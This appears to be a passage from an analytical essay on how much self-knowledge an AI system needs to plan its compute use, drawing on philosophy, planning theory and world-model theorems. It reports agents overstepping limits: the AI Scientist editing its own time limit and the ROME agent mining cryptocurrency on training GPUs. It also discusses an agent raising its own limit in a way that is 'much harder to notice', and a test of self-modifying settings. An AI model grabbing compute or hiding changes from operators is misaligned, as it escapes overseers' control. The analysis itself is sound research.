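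On this reading, the AI Scientist needed very little self-knowledge. It had to connect a failed experiment with a number in the file it was editing. The extra two hours would still count as compute for its work, but they would have gone to the experiment and not to the language model's own reasoning. A person who had never heard of the AI Scientist could have made the same edit for the same reason.

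The system also evidently didn't need to know what hardware it was running on to ask for more time on it. When it wrote up its results, it often invented facts it hadn't been given, and the developers cite the hardware it had used as an example.

### ROME

The second case is ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with Alibaba trained to write software and do other tasks with tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own account, reports that a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting. But the alerts kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

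Among other things, the agent had used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Mining wasn't part of the task instructions, and the agent didn't need it to complete the tasks. The story reached a wide audience in March 2026, when Axios reported it in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

*Let It Flow* gives little evidence that the agent was planning for its own thinking, although the headline suggests an agent pursuing its own interests. The paper describes the mining as "quietly diverting compute away from training", so the immediate effect was to leave less compute for improving the agent. A plan to sell the coins and rent more processors would explain the mining, but the team reports no attempt to do either.

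The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use, which might imply that the mining served some further purpose, but the team doesn't say what it was. It is unclear from the published account whether the agent had a plan that doesn't appear in the logs or repeated something people often do with powerful processors, which it would have read about in its training text.

The mining also did not require much self-location. The agent's commands already ran on the company's machines, so it could use the processors there without knowing that they were the ones training it. If it had known, and had cared about becoming more capable, it would have had a reason not to use them for mining. The case is fairly good evidence that an agent may use whatever compute its commands can reach, but weak evidence that it does so to think better.

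### When is "this process" enough?

Readers of Perry's supermarket story often concluded that every action requires an inner "I". Ruth Millikan attacked this idea in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argues that when people act, they don't generally have to take account of the relation between a word like "I" and what it refers to. Perry (2022) replies in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that he never claimed they did. His point was about which words we need to explain an action to someone else. A man who sees a mug of beer in front of him can reach out and drink without a mental word for himself, because his arm is attached to him.

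Perry (2023) distinguishes this basic ability from self-knowledge that involves names and records. In his example, a soldier named Elwood has lost his memory and his identity tags. When a nurse brings food, he knows who is hungry and whose mouth to put it in. But if someone hands him a list of the soldiers in his battle, he can't say which one he is. Before his injury, he could read on a notice board that Elwood Fritchey had kitchen duty and know that he had to go. Perry calls this "self-attached knowledge" because we learn such facts the way we learn facts about other people, then attach them to ourselves. Someone without the attachment can read that the holder of library card 1234567 always returns books late and not realise the card is theirs.

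Software has the same two kinds of self-knowledge. A program's decision to keep working affects that same program, just as Elwood's hand reaches his own mouth. The robot planner's stop command works this way, and so does a language model's choice to reason longer before it answers. A pointer such as "this process" is enough for these plans, and the software may be arranged so that they don't need even that. But a program that reads about itself in a list needs its name or number to find its own entry.

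| Plan | What the system must know about which process it is |
|---|---|
| Keep working before answering | Nothing, since the decision affects the process that makes it |
| Ask the operator for more time | Nothing, if the operator can see which run sent the request |
| Raise the only time limit it can find | That this limit applies to its own run |
| Raise one limit in a list of forty | Its own job number |
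| Continue the work on a second machine | Which run there is carrying on its work |

*MISR* (2024) turned the third of these plans into a test for language models. The agent gets a series of sums or puzzles that takes more messages than it may send, but it has access to a settings file that controls the limit. In another version, the agent is too slow to finish in time, and the file controls its speed. To pass, the agent has to recognise that the file governs its own conversation. In the hardest version, the new settings must also meet conditions in an accompanying document, or the agent shuts down. That version requires the agent to know more about its settings, but not about its weights.

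A system that doesn't know its job number may still have a workable plan. Suppose one of the van company's forty copies tries to get ten more minutes by editing the list of limits. If it raises one limit at random, it has a 2.5% chance of raising its own. If it raises all forty, it is sure to get its ten minutes, but the company pays for up to 400. If it knows its number, it can raise only its own limit, so the company pays for at most ten extra minutes and the change is probably much harder to notice.

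A bare pointer can also be more reliable than a detailed description. All forty copies can use the rule "if this run is short of time, ask for more", but "if job 17 is short of time, ask for more" is right for only one. When the company moves a copy to another computer, "the machine I am running on" still refers to the right machine, while "machine 9" doesn't. Perry calls this property efficiency and thinks evolution relied on it heavily. For example, two chickens that each see a kernel of corn can both feed themselves by making the same movements.

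"Now" causes more trouble when a program stops and restarts. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes up still believing he is a young man. A program restored from a saved copy makes the same mistake if it still represents itself as having eight minutes left. "This process" refers to the right process, but the program has to check the clock to update how much time is left.

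## How wrong can a self-model be before the plan changes?

A planner uses its self-model to choose between options, so an error in the model matters only if it leads to a worse choice. Someone who thinks caffeine has a half-life of five hours in their body, when it is six, may well have their last coffee at the same time as they would if they knew the correct figure. How large an error can be before it changes the plan depends on the options and the resources each one requires.

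### Asking for four hours

In this invented example, a system has 100 questions to answer. Its operator earns $10 for each right answer and pays $25 for each hour of machine time. The system must request one, two, four or eight hours before it starts. Its records of similar batches suggest that it gets 60% right in one hour, and 8 percentage points more each time the hours double.

| Hours | Right answers | Earnings | Machine cost | Net value |
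|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $600 | $25 | $575 |
| 2 | 68 | $680 | $50 | $630 |
| 4 | 76 | $760 | $100 | $660 |
| 8 | 84 | $840 | $200 | $640 |

The system should ask for four hours. Its self-model supplies only the score after one hour and the gain per doubling. The value of an answer and the price of an hour are facts about its surroundings. The calculation uses no information about weights, circuits or chips.

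The estimate of the gain doesn't have to be very accurate either. If the gain is *g* points per doubling, each doubling earns another 10*g* dollars. Going from two hours to four costs $50, so it pays if *g* is above 5. Going from four hours to eight costs $100, so it pays only if *g* is above 10. Four hours is therefore the best request for any gain between 5 and 10 points. Outside that range, asking for four hours earns less than the best request would, but the difference is small near the ends of the range.

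| True gain per doubling | Best request | Net value of best request | Net value of four hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 hour | $575 | $540 | $35 |
| 4 points | 2 hours | $590 | $580 | $10 |
| 6 points | 4 hours | $620 | $620 | $0 |
| 8 points | 4 hours | $660 | $660 | $0 |
| 12 points | 8 hours | $760 | $740 | $20 |

The 60% starting score doesn't affect the choice, because changing it changes the earnings from every option by the same amount. If the system really gets only 40% right in an hour, it earns $200 less whatever it requests, and four hours is still best. The starting score matters only above 87%, where the system would run out of questions to improve on and two hours would be the better request.

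For the same reason, overconfidence need not change the request. A system that overrates its score by ten points at every time limit makes the same request as a perfectly calibrated one. The request is wrong only if the system badly misjudges how much the extra time would raise its score.

The starting score can matter when the system has different options. Suppose a human expert offers to answer the whole batch for $200 and would get 90 questions right, for a net value of $700. The system should hand the batch over. But if its self-model put its starting score at 70%, it would expect to make $760 by itself and would turn the expert down.

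The system needs an estimate of its gain per doubling that is accurate to within about a factor of two. If it gained as little per doubling as the agent with the "thinking budgets", a second hour would cost $25 and earn about $16, so it should stop after one hour.

A much finer calculation would add very little. If the score rises smoothly between the listed times and the system can request any run length, the best request is about 4.6 hours, which is worth roughly $1 more than four hours.

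### What is more detail worth?

Now suppose the system is less sure of itself. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its gain is 8 points and a 10% chance that it is 12, in which case it should ask for eight hours. It can ask for four hours, ask for eight, or find out the true gain first:

- four hours: 0.9 × $660 + 0.1 × $740 = $668
- eight hours: 0.9 × $640 + 0.1 × $760 = $652
- find out, then choose: 0.9 × $660 + 0.1 × $760 = $670

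Without the extra detail, the system should still ask for four hours and expect $668. The detail is worth $2, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. The value is so low because the detail changes the plan only one time in ten, and then improves the result by $20.

The system should pay at most the same $2 for any fact about the gain, whatever its source. A complete map of the system's circuits might show whether the gain is 8 or 12 points, but as long as the system has the same four options, the map is worth no more to this decision than a reliable tip from an engineer.

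Measuring the gain would cost far more than $2. The system could compare its scores after one hour and after four, which should differ by either 16 points or 24. With 100 fresh questions at each time limit, it would pick the wrong figure by chance about one time in four. With 1,000 at each limit, it would be wrong less than 3% of the time, but the test would take 50 machine-hours and cost $1,250. If the practice answers earn nothing, the system would have to complete more than 600 batches to recover that cost.

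Some decisions justify that kind of expense. One reason is scale. Over 10,000 batches, the $2 becomes $20,000.

Another is that the choice may be close. If gains of 8 and 12 points were equally likely, four hours and eight hours would both have an expected value of $700, and learning which gain was correct before choosing would raise this to $710. Closeness alone isn't enough, though. If the system knew its gain was exactly 10 points, the two requests would again be equally good, so it could pick either and lose nothing.

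Knowing in advance how much compute to use also matters more when the spending can't be reversed. If the operator lets the system extend a run, the system can ask for four hours, check its score and continue only if the score is rising fast enough, so it has little reason to spend resources on an estimate beforehand. An operator who has to sign a one-year contract for the machines can't correct a wrong guess as cheaply.

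### When can a planner leave something out?

Researchers have studied a general form of this question using Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the total reward expected from following it from there, usually with later rewards counting for less.

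State abstraction means sorting states into groups and treating each group as a single state. The worked example already does this, since the system treats all its batches alike even though the room temperature, say, differs between them. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought together many earlier versions of the idea. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the five grouping rules from that work and whether a planner can rely on each.

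| What the states in a group have in common | Is the best plan for the groups also best in reality? |
|---|---|
| The rewards, and the chances of moving to each group | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action if all later choices are optimal | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Two batches can share a best action and still need to be kept in separate groups. Suppose our system can take on a batch that pays $10 per right answer or one that pays $7. Both call for four hours, so the system could group them and still run either one correctly. But the first is worth $660 and the second $432. If the system has time for only one and has grouped them, it can't tell which to accept.

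Walsh and colleagues give a similar case in a small grid world, where the agent's position matters but two other features, a colour and a counter, don't affect the best plan. Leaving both out of the model is safe, and makes it 10,000 times smaller if each can take 100 values. Although the agent's best action depends only on its horizontal position, standard planning methods produce a worse plan if they keep only that coordinate.

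States in the real world are seldom exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies what happens when a planner groups states that are only similar. The planner may do worse, but only by a bounded amount.

Value equivalence is a broader version of the principle, which compares whole models instead of grouping states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, a calculation that many planning methods repeat over and over. It revises the estimated value *v* of a state *s* under a given policy:

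new *v(s)* = expected value of [*r* + *γ* × *v(s′)*]

Here *r* is the reward for the next step, *s′* is the state that step leads to, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for all the policies and value estimates that matter to the planner, even if they differ in every other way.

The more policies and value estimates the planner needs, the fewer models are good enough. Describing how a world with ten states and two actions changes takes 180 independent probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula showing that at most 100 of these can vary freely if the planner needs two policies and five value estimates, none of them redundant. With ten estimates instead of five, only the true model is good enough. A planner that has to be ready for every possible purpose therefore needs a perfect model.

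The researchers also compared small models trained for value equivalence with equally small ones trained the usual way, to predict the next state. They planned with each model and tested the plans in simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better plans, especially when the models had to be very small. A planner with little room for a self-model may similarly do better to use it for predicting the results of its options than for a general description of itself.

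A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosened the requirement so that a model only has to give the right final value for each policy, regardless of the updates along the way. Many different models can qualify even if the planner considers every policy, and the best policy under any of them is also best in reality. In the worked example, the policies are the four possible requests, so any self-model that puts their net values at $575, $630, $660 and $640 qualifies.

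Even this is stricter than the example requires. A self-model that assumes a gain of 6 points puts the value of four hours at $620, which is wrong but still leads to the right request. But leaving out a single policy can lead to the wrong plan. If the true gain is 12 points and the system has accurate figures for one, two and four hours but none for eight, it may never consider eight hours, its best option.

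DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns a model designed to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reproduce the game itself. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model often evaluates policies inaccurately, especially policies unlike those that produced its training data. MuZero partly avoids these errors because its search favours familiar kinds of move, for which the model is more accurate. Similarly, a system whose runs have all lasted one to four hours could have a self-model that is accurate for runs of that length but poor for a hundred-hour run.

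### How much of a maze do people keep in mind?

People seem to leave out a lot when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested this with mazes on a computer screen. Their theory gives every possible mental map of a maze a score:

value of the map = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of obstacles on the map

The person loses one point for each step to the goal and one for each obstacle they keep in mind. The theory measures a map's usefulness in the real maze, so a map that leaves out an important wall scores badly even if the plan looked good on the map.

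In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles and a cross-shaped wall in the middle. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted these ratings well. People reported little awareness of many obstacles that had been visible the whole time, and these tended to be the ones that, according to the theory, people leave out of their mental map of the maze.

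People might also remember an obstacle just because they passed close to it. To test this, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but still affected which path was best. Participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to choose the real one. The theory predicted how often they were right and how confident they felt.

Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned anything. One looked at the maze patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path an original participant had taken. The theory still helped predict the original participants' answers after the researchers took the control groups' answers into account, so looking and moving can't fully explain what the original participants remembered.

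In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The theory predicted which ones they would uncover and for how long. The researchers also tested ten other explanations, such as distance from the goal. Their theory was one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures in the study.

It is less clear how people find such a good map. Ho and colleagues calculated the theory's predictions by having a computer plan with every possible subset of the obstacles, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles. Planning once with all seven would take a person less effort. The researchers acknowledged this and said they weren't describing the steps people actually take.

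*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less demanding method. The planner starts with an almost empty map and imagines moving towards the goal. At each step it looks a little way ahead, adds any obstacle in its path, and gradually forgets those it no longer needs. In simulated mazes, this method stored fewer obstacles on average than the earlier theory did, without producing worse plans.

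Chen and colleagues re-analysed the data from Ho's experiments. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, their predictions correlated with what people uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory. In the memory experiment they highlight, the two theories did almost equally well (0.95 and 0.93). The newer theory therefore looks like the better description of how people build their maps, although in both theories the maps leave out most of what doesn't matter.

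All this concerns models of mazes, not of oneself, so it supports the general principle more than any claim about self-knowledge. But a system could build its self-model the same way, starting with "more time helps" and estimating the size of the gain only when it has to choose between four hours and eight.

### Is the question hard or the machine faulty?

People in the maze experiments could look at the screen again, so they would notice an obstacle they had left out once their imagined path ran into it. A system may have nothing similar to check its self-model against, so it could leave out an important distinction and never detect the omission.

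Suppose our system has a single label, "slow run", for every batch that is behind schedule after an hour. Most of these runs are slow because the questions are hard, and more time will help. One in ten is slow because the machine is faulty, and the system should move the job elsewhere. Again with invented figures, the two actions have these results:

| Action | If the questions are hard | If the machine is faulty |
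|---|---|---|
| Ask for three more hours | gains $85 | loses $75 |
| Move to another machine | loses $25 | gains $300 |

With only one label, the system has to treat all slow runs alike. Its best plan is to always ask for more time, which gains $69 on average, compared with $7.50 for always moving. If it could tell the two conditions apart, it would gain $106.50. The distinction is worth $37.50 per slow run, while knowing the exact gain per doubling was worth $2, even though each detail changes the plan one time in ten. A wrong guess about the gain makes the request slightly worse, but a system that can't tell the two kinds of slow run apart asks for more time on a faulty machine when it should move.

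Engineers face much the same problem when they train large models. They spread the work over many processors, and one slow processor can hold up the rest. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined such delays at ByteDance. The main causes were an uneven division of the model between machines, input texts of different lengths, and pauses while Python cleared unused memory. Faulty machines rarely caused delays, but the delays they did cause tended to be severe. An engineer who blamed every delay on uneven inputs would usually be right to rule out faulty hardware, but would miss some of the worst delays.

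A system won't necessarily correct this kind of mistake with experience. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, studied agents that learn which states to group together. One type of agent judges each grouping by how well it can predict that grouping's labels. A grouping that merges two states with different best actions can do very well on this test because it leaves the agent fewer things to predict. The agent then acts on that grouping and never collects data that would show the grouping is wrong.

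In our example, the system could learn to predict very accurately when the label "slow run" will apply. But it would always respond by asking for more time, so it would never discover that moving the job sometimes gains $300. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that for some problems, an agent of this type keeps losing at a steady rate however long it runs. An agent that judges groupings by how well they predict value avoids this, and its total losses grow only about as fast as the square root of its running time. Our system could find a similar clue in its gains and losses. Asking for more time gains $85 in nine slow runs out of ten and loses $75 in the other, which suggests that the label covers two different conditions.

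The system could check whether the machine is causing a slowdown, without any technical knowledge, by timing itself on a question it has answered many times before. If that question also takes much longer than usual, the machine is probably the cause and the system should move the job.

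## Do theorems about control and planning require a detailed self-model?

A system that times itself on a familiar question uses very little knowledge of its own workings, but some well-known theorems seem to imply that it needs much more. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. If "model" is taken in a demanding sense, a program that manages its own running time would have to contain a detailed model of itself.

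Engineers in 1970 often modelled a system before trying to control it, but they treated this as one approach among several. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that control requires a model, and that a brain must also model its surroundings to keep its owner alive.

### The thermostat as a model of the room

A regulator is whatever acts on a system to keep the outcome steady. A thermostat, for example, acts on a room by turning a heater on or off. The outcome is the room's temperature a few minutes later, which depends on its current temperature and whether the heater is on. Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by the entropy of these outcomes, which measures how much they vary. If the room always ended up at exactly 21°C, the entropy would be zero.

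Conant and Ashby use the word "model" very broadly. Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and a subway map that gets only the connections right. The underlying idea is a homomorphism, a mapping from one system to another that preserves some of the first system's structure but can map different things to the same thing. A simple thermostat maps every temperature below 21°C to "heater on" and every other temperature to "heater off". It is therefore a two-state model of the room that leaves out the windows, the furniture and the difference between 12°C and 18°C.

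According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state of the system. To see why, suppose that at 17°C a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to 20°C and sometimes one that leads to 21°C. The outcomes would vary less if it favoured whichever of the two temperatures was already more common, so it can't be one of the best regulators. All the actions that a best regulator takes at 17°C must therefore have the same result, and a designer can keep one and drop the rest.

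The flaw is that a good regulator may keep more than one action for the same state. A thermostat with two identical heaters could pick one at random whenever the room is cold. It would work as well as one that always used the same heater, but it would have no fixed action for each temperature. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators exist and called them "unnecessarily complex". They therefore proved their claim only for the simplest of the best regulators, although the paper's title states it for every good one.

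*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises the more serious objection that the mapping can assign the same action to every state. A heater that never switches off could count as a model of a room whose temperature it happens to keep steady.

The theorem therefore requires very little of a program that manages its own running time. The rule "if the job is late, ask for more time; otherwise carry on" already maps every state of the job to one of two actions.

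Conant and Ashby also explain when more information helps a regulator. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body produce more heat. But if cold air reaches the cow's skin, its temperature rises without falling first, because the nervous system reacts to the cold air before the blood cools. Similarly, a program can request more time once it is late, or as soon as it detects an unusually large batch. Requesting time early works better, but it requires more information about the batches rather than about the program itself.

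### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. Under their definition, a regulator has a model of a system if an outside observer can consistently describe the regulator as having beliefs about the system, whether or not the two resemble each other.

This definition of a good regulator starts with a "good set" of acceptable states, such as room temperatures from 19°C to 25°C. A thermostat is a good regulator if there is some group of acceptable combined states of the thermostat and room that the two never leave once they are in it.

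Suppose a thermostat switches on when its sensor reads 21°C and off when it reads 23°C, and the room warms or cools by one degree at each step. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combined states: on at 21°C, on at 22°C, off at 23°C and off at 22°C. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 21°C or 22°C when it is on, and at 22°C or 23°C when it is off.

These beliefs also change sensibly in response to new readings. If the thermostat is on and the sensor then reads 23°C, a person would conclude that the room is at 23°C. The thermostat switches off, and the belief corresponding to its off state is "22°C or 23°C", which is correct but less precise. The definition permits this kind of forgetting, so a regulator can discard details it doesn't need.

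Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can describe every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the description may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change as they gradually rule out suspects. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, and another observer could attribute different ones to the same system. The theorem therefore can't establish that a system represents anything and uses that representation to plan, which a self-model requires.

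The same theorem covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary that a good regulator of itself must have a model of its *environment*. In their framework, the beliefs are always about the environment, even if the good set contains only states of the regulator. If a program keeps its own memory use below a limit, for example, an observer can describe it as having beliefs about the files users send. This doesn't imply that the program has a model of its memory chips or its own code.

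### Regulation as compression

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) measures shared information, so the result depends less on how an observer chooses to describe the system. Suppose we record a room's temperature once with the thermostat working and once with it disconnected. The first record is more regular, so a computer can store it in a shorter file. Ruffini measures each record by the length of the shortest program that would print it, and counts a regulator as good if it shortens that program.

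The regulator contains a model of the world, in this sense, if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest description of the world shorter. Let *M* be the number of bits this saves and *Δ* the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the record. Ruffini proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most

constant × 2^(*M* − *Δ*)

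If the thermostat shortens the record by 100 bits, this limit is about a thousand times lower for a combination that shares 90 bits than for one that shares 100 bits.

Nobody can compute these shortest programs in general, so researchers would have to use ordinary compression software. The limit also applies to each combination separately, and many individually unlikely combinations can be likely in total. The result is evidence that successful regulators tend to share information with their surroundings, but it does not prove that each of them must.

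Ruffini's example is a home thermostat. Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which under certain conditions requires a perfect controller to contain a working copy of whatever generates the disturbances. A simple on/off thermostat doesn't meet this standard because it lets the temperature drift up and down. But Ruffini still counts it as a regulator, with "a very compressed model" in which heating warms the room and conditions change slowly.

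### What an agent with many goals must know

Unlike a thermostat, a planner may have to pursue many different goals. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an agent could do this without a world model, which predicts what each action leads to.

The setting is a Markov decision process, as in the previous section, but without rewards. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a larger goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth *n* is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

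The failure rate *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves some goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The failure rate must hold for every goal up to depth *n*.

Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can work out how its environment behaves. If *p* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of *p* that satisfies

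error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For a probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the agent's estimate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87 at depth 5, but only from 0.47 to 0.53 at depth 500. An error limit of 0.50 or more rules nothing out, because every probability is within 0.50 of 0.5. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must estimate the probability to within 0.10 if it can handle goals of depth 500.

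The formula allows large relative errors for rare events. Suppose a machine has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in any hour. At depth 50 with a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability of a breakdown. An agent could therefore treat breakdowns as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The ByteDance study of slow processors found that faults like this can be rare and still cause some of the worst delays.

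The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent will send 20 jobs to a server where each has a 70% chance of finishing within an hour. The agent succeeds if it first presses button A and at most *k* jobs finish in time, or if it first presses button B and more than *k* do. A good agent presses the button for the more likely result.

When *k* is 0, the agent should press B. As *k* increases, "at most *k*" becomes more likely, and at some point the agent should switch to A. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, 14, and dividing that by 20 recovers the probability, 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 13, 14 or 15, which makes the estimate less exact.

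Each attempt adds two simple goals, one for returning to the starting point and one for the result. The choice of button adds one more, so a goal with 20 attempts has depth 41. Deeper goals allow more attempts and therefore a more precise estimate.

The proof treats the agent as a black box, so it applies to any design. But it only shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to work out the probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan.

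They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Goals of depth 600 reduced the latter error only to 0.031, presumably because most of what remained was the agents' own error. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. However, the researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model, not whether an agent needs one.

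Theorem 2 reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants, but not how likely. If every action in an environment has the same effects, any choice is as good as any other, whether the wanted outcome has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so no one can infer the probability from the agent's choices.

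A system that only has to decide which of two machines to use for the next hour can make the best choice if it knows which machine is more likely to finish the job. If it has to choose between finishing two of the next three jobs on one machine and three of the next five on another, knowing which machine is more reliable may not be enough.

### The machine as part of the environment

We can apply Theorem 1 to planning about compute by treating the machine that does the work as part of the environment. A state might record which machine a job is on, how many hours are left and whether the job is finished. The actions could be to continue, ask the operator for another hour or move the job. The agent must then account for probabilities such as the chance that another hour finishes the job and the chance that the operator agrees to a request.

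The chance that another hour is enough describes the system's returns to compute, so it belongs to a functional self-model. If the true chance is 0.5 and the system can carry out plans of depth 500 with a failure rate of 0.1, its choices must reveal this chance to within 0.03. In the four-hour example, the system could be wrong about its gain by a factor of nearly two and still make the right request. The theorem is stricter because it covers many goals instead of one decision, much as value equivalence requires a better model when a planner must serve more purposes.

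Longer plans therefore need more accurate probabilities, but only for the states that the goals distinguish. If no goal depends on the value of a weight, the states can leave weights out. If we did include them, there would be goals such as "eventually change weight 5,000 to 0.3", and an agent that was good at those would have to know how its actions affect single weights. (The recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own complete text, but not that planning requires this.)

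Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a related theorem about larger actions, such as "pick up the orange block", which takes a robot arm many small movements. An agent that can reliably achieve the intended outcomes of a set of such actions must have a partial world model that covers those outcomes. "Ask for three more hours" is the same kind of action, and a system can predict its outcome without tracking what each processor does. In table-top robot tasks, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones. But leaving out the wrong things made planning worse. When a block-stacking robot had a perfect simulator but a faulty list of possible actions, its plans failed badly if it had little time to search.

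A coarse set of states also has to predict what happens next well enough. The theorem assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The label "slow run" from the previous section violates this assumption, because a run that is still slow after three extra hours is more likely to be on a faulty machine than one that has just slowed down. The system could fix this by also recording how long the run has been slow, or the result of the timing test.

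### Hidden states, deadlines and shutdown

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but a real system may observe only a clock and its own scores. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below 0.5.

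In this extension, however, the goals still refer to the true states, including those the agent can't see. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may not need to know the underlying world at all. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same to the agent, its best choices don't depend on how the world works. A system whose goals concern only its scores and the time could therefore plan well without knowing what kind of chip it runs on, unless different chips lead to different scores or times.

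Many of the goals in these proofs require the agent to reach a state "eventually", with no deadline. Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states might fail if delays were penalized. This gap is important for plans about compute, which mostly concern limited time. We could add the number of hours left to the state, as above, but the clock would then have to restart with each new job. The theorem requires that the agent be able to return to earlier states, which would be impossible if the clock only ran down.

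It is also hard to keep one failure rate for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied agents that choose each action from the goal and the current state alone. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, any failure rate below 1 breaks down for some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. Where the agent does well, its error is at most

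1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)] + *δp*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 2*δ*)

With a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this limit is 0.14 at depth 5, 0.04 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. For shallow goals it is much tighter than Theorem 1's limit, but it covers only the transitions that the agent passes. Lu and colleagues add that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter to their task. So a system could know very accurately what another hour would achieve and still be entirely wrong about its own hardware.

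The environment must also have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities. A computer has finitely many states, though far too many to list. Fixed probabilities are a bigger problem, because a system that keeps learning may need less time for the same job next month.

The theorem also treats the agent's way of choosing as given. This assumption suits a planner that sends jobs to a separate program, but is less suitable for a language model deciding whether to think for longer, because the extra compute may change the choices themselves.

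Permanent shutdown breaks another assumption, that every state is reachable from every other. The proof relies on the agent returning to the same situation many times, so that repeated attempts reveal a probability. If the agent raises its own time limit and the operator shuts it down for good, there are no more attempts, and the proof can't be used to estimate the chance that raising the limit leads to shutdown. The proof can work again if the operator restarts the program each time.

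An agent that wants to finish its job would still benefit from knowing how risky it is to raise the limit. That risk depends on whether the operator notices the change and how the operator responds, and the agent could not learn either from a list of its own weights.

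## What do today's language models know about themselves?

Most language models can name their developer, because the answer is in their training text or their instructions. Facts about themselves that appear in neither are harder for them to report. Researchers have tested models on technical facts of this kind, such as the number format a model is running in, and on functional ones, such as whether the model will solve a given problem. Unmodified models mostly fail the technical tests. They do better at predicting their own success, though they tend to overestimate it.

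### Which number format am I running in?

Precision makes a good test because the experimenter knows which number format the model uses. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, while a 2-bit integer has only four possible values. Coarser formats save memory but add rounding errors, which can make the model's answers worse.

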